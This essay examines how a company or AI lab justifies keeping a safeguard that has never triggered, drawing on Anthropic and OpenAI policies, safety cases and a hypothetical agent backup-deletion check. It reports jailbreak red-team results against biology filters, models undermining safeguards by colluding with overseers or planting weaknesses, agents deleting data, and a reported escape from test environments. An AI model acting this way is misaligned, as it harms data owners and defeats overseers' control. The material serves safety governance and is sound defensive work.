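Keeping the backup-deletion check for another year would cost the company $4 million, so it needs reasons to keep the check, just as it would need reasons to remove it. AI labs already write down why they think their models are safe enough to use, partly because of their own policies and partly because of new laws. Some of their methods suit a safeguard that never triggers, although nobody seems to have written those policies or laws with such a safeguard in mind.

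### What the rules require now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, took effect on July 8, 2026. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months describing its safeguards. It must keep its practices in line with that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It should also make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. The next Risk Report must discuss noteworthy changes, even temporary ones, and how they affected the level of risk. The February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under version 3 of the policy, has a section on such changes for each of its four risk categories.

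Anthropic has a stricter duty for its ASL-3 protections, the filters and other measures it uses against chemical and biological weapons. It promises to "maintain or improve on" them, so the details may change, but any replacements must be at least as robust. Anthropic could not meet that standard just by showing that a safeguard had never triggered, because that is no evidence of how robust the remaining measures are.

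These duties work only if Anthropic knows that its practices have changed. In February, it could not have reported the eleven-month gap in its filters, because nobody there had noticed it yet.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ties safeguards to what a model can do. A model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. An internal group recommends the safeguards, executives accept or reject its advice, and a board committee provides oversight. One footnote comes close to the case of a safeguard that has never triggered, stating that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

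OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). That reason is unrelated to whether a safeguard has been used. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

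Developers of the most capable models also face legal duties under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act, which has a code of practice they can follow to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet SB 53 and the code. OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For models under the EU rules, it updates its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples are a more capable model, riskier uses and a serious incident. Removing a safeguard the justification relied on would presumably count too.

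OpenAI also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It publishes any material change to the framework, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's legal framework mentions removing a safeguard for lack of use. Both would make it harder to drop an important safeguard quietly, but neither would help the manager decide whether to keep the backup-deletion check. They also cover a limited set of dangers. OpenAI's definition of a systemic risk includes incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The $10 billion deletion exceeds the financial threshold, but an agent's mistake inside one company may not fit any of OpenAI's four categories, which are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

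### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers in aviation and nuclear power already write them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them to AI labs on the grounds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough.

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states what is safe and under what conditions. The evidence consists of test results, records and analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people often leave it out. For example, the manager claims that the company can do without the check and offers an empty log as evidence. Writing down the missing argument would mean explaining why an empty log supports that claim, which would expose the other possible reasons the log is empty.

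In 2024, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues described four kinds of argument that a developer can make in a safety case for AI: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that other measures would stop it from doing so, that it can be trusted, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. An argument for the backup-deletion check is of the second kind. The developer assumes that an agent might attempt the deletion and has to show that the attempt would fail.

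In 2025, Clymer and colleagues worked through a hypothetical example of a developer evaluating its safeguards against misuse. The developer pays experts to break the safeguards and measures how much effort that takes. It then uses a model of attackers' behaviour to estimate how many would give up and how much risk would remain. None of these steps requires a real attacker to have triggered a safeguard.

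*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, makes a particular context part of its definition of a safety case. A case for the backup-deletion check would therefore need rewriting if the company gave its agents a different kind of work.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases as a "north star", because new abilities emerge in AI models and make it hard to be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. The same difficulty applies to a safeguard against a rare deletion, because nobody can calculate from a model's design how often it will misunderstand a request, the way an engineer can calculate the strength of a containment building.

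### How Anthropic argued for its biology filters

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) shows how a lab can defend a safeguard without counting how often it triggers. Anthropic wrote it to justify the protections on its models against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said nobody could estimate the size of this risk from solid real-world statistics, so it used a largely qualitative argument.

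Anthropic assumed, as it did later when it assessed the gap in its filters, that an attacker would need repeated help over weeks or months to make such a weapon. The attacker would therefore need what Anthropic calls a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question without making the answers much worse. So the filters had to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, and Anthropic had to notice and fix any that people found.

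The evidence came mostly from people trying to break earlier versions of the filters. In a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons, 339 participants got past the filters on the first question, but only four answered all eight. Those four took about 50 hours on average, and each took at least an estimated 33. In an earlier test, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that extracted nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

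Anthropic also tested the filters it was about to release.

| Test | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Questions from a public set on hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Questions from a public virology test | 72.3% |
| Requests from Anthropic's own trial of planning an attack | 100% |
| 10,000 disguised versions of 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |

The lower figures are less alarming than they look, because the public sets leave out the most dangerous questions and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them. All 10,000 examples behind the 99.7% came from the same 25 questions, which makes that figure weaker evidence than it seems. Anthropic acknowledged a larger weakness in the human tests. The filters it released were smaller than those in the public challenge and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

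Anthropic then estimated how often the protection would fail. Because it could fix jailbreaks quickly, it expected an effective, publicly known one to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. In one experiment, retraining a filter on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

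This argument would be just as strong if no terrorist had ever asked one of Anthropic's models for help. It depends on how an attack would work and how well the filters resist one, and Anthropic could study both in advance. The company can argue for its backup-deletion check in the same way.

The report also listed events that would make Anthropic reconsider, including changes in the threat, leaked credentials and differences in protection between products. If Anthropic learned of a change that could materially weaken the argument, a designated executive had to investigate and act within 30 days. Anthropic would reassess the whole argument at least once a year, and it planned to keep an inventory of where its models ran and to test the safeguards across products. The contractors' platforms, where the filters were off, may not have counted as a product, in which case an inventory that was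 complete by its own definition could still have missed them.

Anthropic suggested only responses that would strengthen the protections, such as adding filters or paying larger rewards for reported weaknesses. It named no finding that would lead it to drop or narrow a safeguard. That is understandable for a new defence against weapons, but a company that justified all its safeguards this way would only ever add more.

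### A written justification for the check

The company could justify its backup-deletion check in a two- or three-page document. The entries below draw on lab policies and ideas from engineering and economics, but their combination is a proposal, and the company's figures are invented. Suppose the company now also runs a general filter on its agents' commands.

| Entry | What the company might write | Where the idea comes from |
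|---|---|---|
| Danger | Agents can delete the data and backups, and engineers expect one attempt a century | Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report |
| Planted tests | The check missed 20 of 400 varied deletion commands | The same report, with intervals added |
| Coverage | Every route to the backups, with the date of its last test | The same report's inventory |
| Added protection | The check stopped 66 commands that the general filter missed | Nuclear importance measures |
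| Full cost | $4 million a year, plus delays and false alarms | The break-even rule |
| Conditions for removal | Three findings, any of which would be enough | OpenAI's conditions under which a justification lapses, extended to removal |
| Owner | A named engineer and a deputy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Review | After any change to the model, its permissions or its users, and at least once a year | Anthropic's 2025 report, with permissions and users made explicit |

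The entry on the danger should explain how an agent could cause the loss. The company can cite the PocketOS and Grigorev cases, then show which of its own agents have similar access. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a risk likewise needs a plausible causal pathway before OpenAI tracks it closely.

The company also has to say whether the safeguard is meant to stop only mistakes or also deliberate evasion. OpenAI's framework includes a category for models that undermine their safeguards, for instance by colluding with a model that oversees them or planting weaknesses in a safeguard's code. If OpenAI finds this tendency in a highly capable model, its case for the safeguards has to hold even if the model tries to undermine them. A check that stops careless deletions may not stop an agent that is trying to get around it, and planted tests that use ordinary commands would not reveal that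 weakness.

The lab should report the test results with confidence intervals and break them down by type of command. The check missed 5% of the 400 commands, with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 7.6%. If 300 of them were plain and 100 were ambiguous, the check might have missed 3 of the plain ones (1%, with an interval of 0.3% to 2.9%) and 17 of the ambiguous ones (17%, with an interval of 11% to 26%). A reader who thinks a real attempt would probably be ambiguous should use the 17%, not the overall 5%.

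To measure what the check adds, the company can send the same 400 commands to both safeguards and count those that only the check stops.

| | General filter stopped it | General filter missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Check stopped it | 314 | 66 |
| Check missed it | 6 | 14 |

The check stops 95% of the commands but adds protection only for the 66 that the filter missed, which are 16.5% of the total (13% to 20%). If agents attempt the deletion once a century, that added protection is worth $16.5 million a year, four times what the check costs. The engineers had calculated $98 million because they assumed that nothing else would stop the deletion. With the filter taken into account, the check breaks even if agents attempt the deletion about once every 400 years.

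If the coverage entry shows an uncovered route, this figure is too high. Suppose a third of all attempts would go through the storage provider's interface, where the check does not run. The check would then be worth $11 million a year. Closing the gap would be worth up to $5.5 million a year, and might be a better use of the company's money than improving the check elsewhere.

The cost entry should include everything the company would save by removing the check. This matters more for safeguards that monitor everything a model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. If a lab spent $500 million a year on the computing being monitored, that would add $100 million. A safeguard that expensive needs a much stronger justification than one that costs $4 million, and cheaper versions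 deserve serious study.

### Deciding in advance when to remove it

The company should write down the conditions for removing the check before it knows whether the evidence will meet them. Otherwise, the check's supporters can keep asking for more tests, and its critics can pick whichever measure looks worst. Given the figures above, the document might name three findings, any one of which would justify removal.

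- The company removes the agents' permission to delete backups, and the permissions alone then stop 300 varied test deletions out of 300, sent by every known route. The 95% upper limit on their miss rate would be 1%, so the check would prevent at most about $1 million of losses a year.
- An offline copy of the data reduces the loss from $10 billion to less than $2.4 billion, the point at which the check stops paying for itself.
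- Tests on the agents, such as rerunning sessions that came close to a deletion, lower the expected rate to less than one attempt in 400 years.

The list does not include a number of years without a trigger, because the company would need 7,500 of them. The findings on the list give the manager something practical to work on, since any of them might take months. If the company obtains one of these findings, it should remove the check without reopening the argument.

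The document needs a named owner, since a duty that belongs to a department can disappear when the department changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Either way, naming an owner and a deputy would make it easier to find out who is responsible for a particular safeguard. The owner's job and budget should not depend on the safeguard, because the owner would then have a reason to keep it when the company needs an impartial opinion.

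The owner should review the document whenever the model, its permissions or its users change. Anthropic's 2025 report required a similar review before the company released a significantly different model, put an existing one into a new product, or offered a new form of access that could make safeguards harder to enforce. A yearly review catches slow changes, such as a rising bill or a growing number of exemptions. This review should be short if nothing has changed, because a company that must rewrite the justification for every minor control each year will end up copying last year's text.

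### Who should have to prove what

If neither side can prove its case, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The company can work out how heavy that burden should be. Let q be the chance that the engineers are right about one attempt a century, and suppose that otherwise the agents would never attempt the deletion. The check is worth keeping if

q × yearly worth if the danger is real > yearly cost

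| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Yearly worth if the danger is real | Keep if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check with no other filter | $4 million | $95 million | 4% |
| Check behind the general filter | $4 million | $16.5 million | 24% |
| Second signature on refunds | $40,000 | $50,000 | 80% |

With no other filter, the manager would have to be about 96% sure that the danger was not real before removing the check. With the general filter in place, the manager only has to be 76% sure. The second signature would stop five bad refunds a year in this example if its supporters are right, and they have to be 80% sure that they are right to justify keeping it. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to remove a cheap safeguard against a huge loss, and on whoever wants to keep an expensive safeguard against a small one.

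Another reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a safeguard is that wrongly removing one is usually harder to undo than wrongly keeping one. People trying to meet a deadline also tend to win arguments against those who raise concerns. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not securing its models well enough. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, according to the article, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. The employees were asking for more protection rather than defending an old safeguard, but they also had to prove a danger that had not yet appeared. OpenAI now says it is committed to safety and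 acts promptly on reported problems.

The case for making whoever wants to keep a safeguard justify it is that nobody can prove a danger does not exist. If critics had to do so, every safeguard would be permanent. The owner also knows the safeguard best and can test it most easily, so it is reasonable to expect the owner to show that it works. Anthropic made a related point in its 2025 report when it declined to read its own standard as requiring measures whose costs were out of proportion to their benefits.

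A company can divide the burden of proof according to what each side can find out. The owner of the backup-deletion check should have to show that it runs on every route, stops planted deletions and adds protection beyond the general filter. If the owner can't show this within a few months, the company should repair or replace the check. The manager should have to show that the danger is gone or that something else covers it. If the owner has done the tests and the manager has no evidence except the log, the check stays until the next review.

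AI labs have not settled this question. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3 recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety, but Anthropic no longer promises to meet that standard regardless of what its rivals do. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It would still hold itself to the standard if it had a clear lead with a highly capable model. The argument about rivals has some force for decisions to release a model, but much less for the backup-deletion check, because a company that drops such a check gains at most $4 million a year over its competitors and would itself bear most of any resulting loss.

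OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says that, as a precaution, the company has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous capability without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out.

### Labs that assess themselves

A justification is less convincing if the people who write it also decide whether it is good enough. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually have the final say on whether a Risk Report's assessment is adequate. If the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it. A third party reviews Anthropic about once a year, but only to check whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic has to get an outside opinion on a report's substance only if it has a highly capable model and has removed important information from the report's public version,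 or if the trust asks for one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the reports a gain in transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Employees provide some of the missing scrutiny. At least 200 at Anthropic receive the full report, and they can report suspected violations anonymously. In March 2026 Anthropic announced that employees could also make informal inquiries about possible violations, which may suit someone who notices an odd gap but isn't sure it breaks a rule.

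Such channels depend on people feeling free to use them. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them had co-led its work on safety cases. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. The letter is one side of a dispute, but such fear would weaken any internal safety case, because the people who know where a safeguard fails would be less likely to mention it.

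Outside assessors need enough access to be useful. In November 2026 OpenAI invited four organisations to examine its work from inside. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December one of them, Apollo Research, had complained that OpenAI limited its assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Partial access can hide a safeguard's gaps, since an assessor who sees only the traffic a filter covers cannot discover the traffic it misses.

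A simpler outside test would be enough for the hypothetical company. It could pay a firm to spend two weeks trying to delete a decoy backup by any route, then attach the results to the justification. The test would cost a small fraction of what the check costs each year.

### Arguing towards a conclusion

People who set out to show that something is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review in 2009 found that those involved had treated it as paperwork, because they widely assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for 30 years was safe. They had in effect used a long record without disaster as a reason not to look for the danger. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, objects to safety cases more generally. She argues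 that engineers should look for ways a system could be unsafe instead of arguing that it is safe.

OpenAI's guidelines for its training runs contain a partial answer. According to 卜 (Bu)'s Chinese-language news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not help write a safety case must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately. The training team must respond, and each of the senior leaders who review the case can then veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready to pause all affected runs if anyone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case. The guidelines also call for runs to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published the guidelines in September 2026.

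If the owner of the backup-deletion check wants to keep it, the owner is probably biased towards finding it useful, so the dissenter should try to show that the permissions and the general filter already prevent the same deletions. If the manager wants to remove the check, the dissenter should look for a way that a deletion would then succeed. If the dissenter doesn't change any decisions in several years, that role may also have become a formality.

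Safety cases still have an advantage over an unwritten belief that a safeguard is or isn't needed. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Safety Cases* that such cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. A false assumption is also easier to find when it is written down. If the Nimrod's 30 years of flying had been listed as evidence for a claim about the risk of fire, a reader could have asked whether those flights had ever tested the part that failed.

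### Thresholds that change

A lab can also meet its standards by rewriting them. Anthropic's policy defines a level of automated AI research at which its models would need stronger safeguards, and Anthropic revised that definition in April 2026 and again in July. In May it revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it described stronger safeguards for the model's release. The framework had left those standards to be written later, so OpenAI broke no promise, but it was deciding which safeguards were good enough while it had a product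 waiting to be released.

The standards can also be too vague to break. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which introduced the framework, promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework was not much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards generally did not state how much assurance the safeguards had to provide.

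Some revisions are justified. Anthropic explained in July that its earlier wording could have counted steady or slowing progress as dramatic acceleration if AI tools were all that kept progress from slowing further. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow, but worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the changes on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, even if many readers had taken it as binding.

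Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions, which lets outsiders see what has changed. For a single safeguard, the company can go further by applying both the old and new conditions for keeping it at the first review after a change. If the safeguard would stay under one set of conditions but not the other, someone other than the person who proposed the change should approve the decision to keep or remove it, after reading the reasons.
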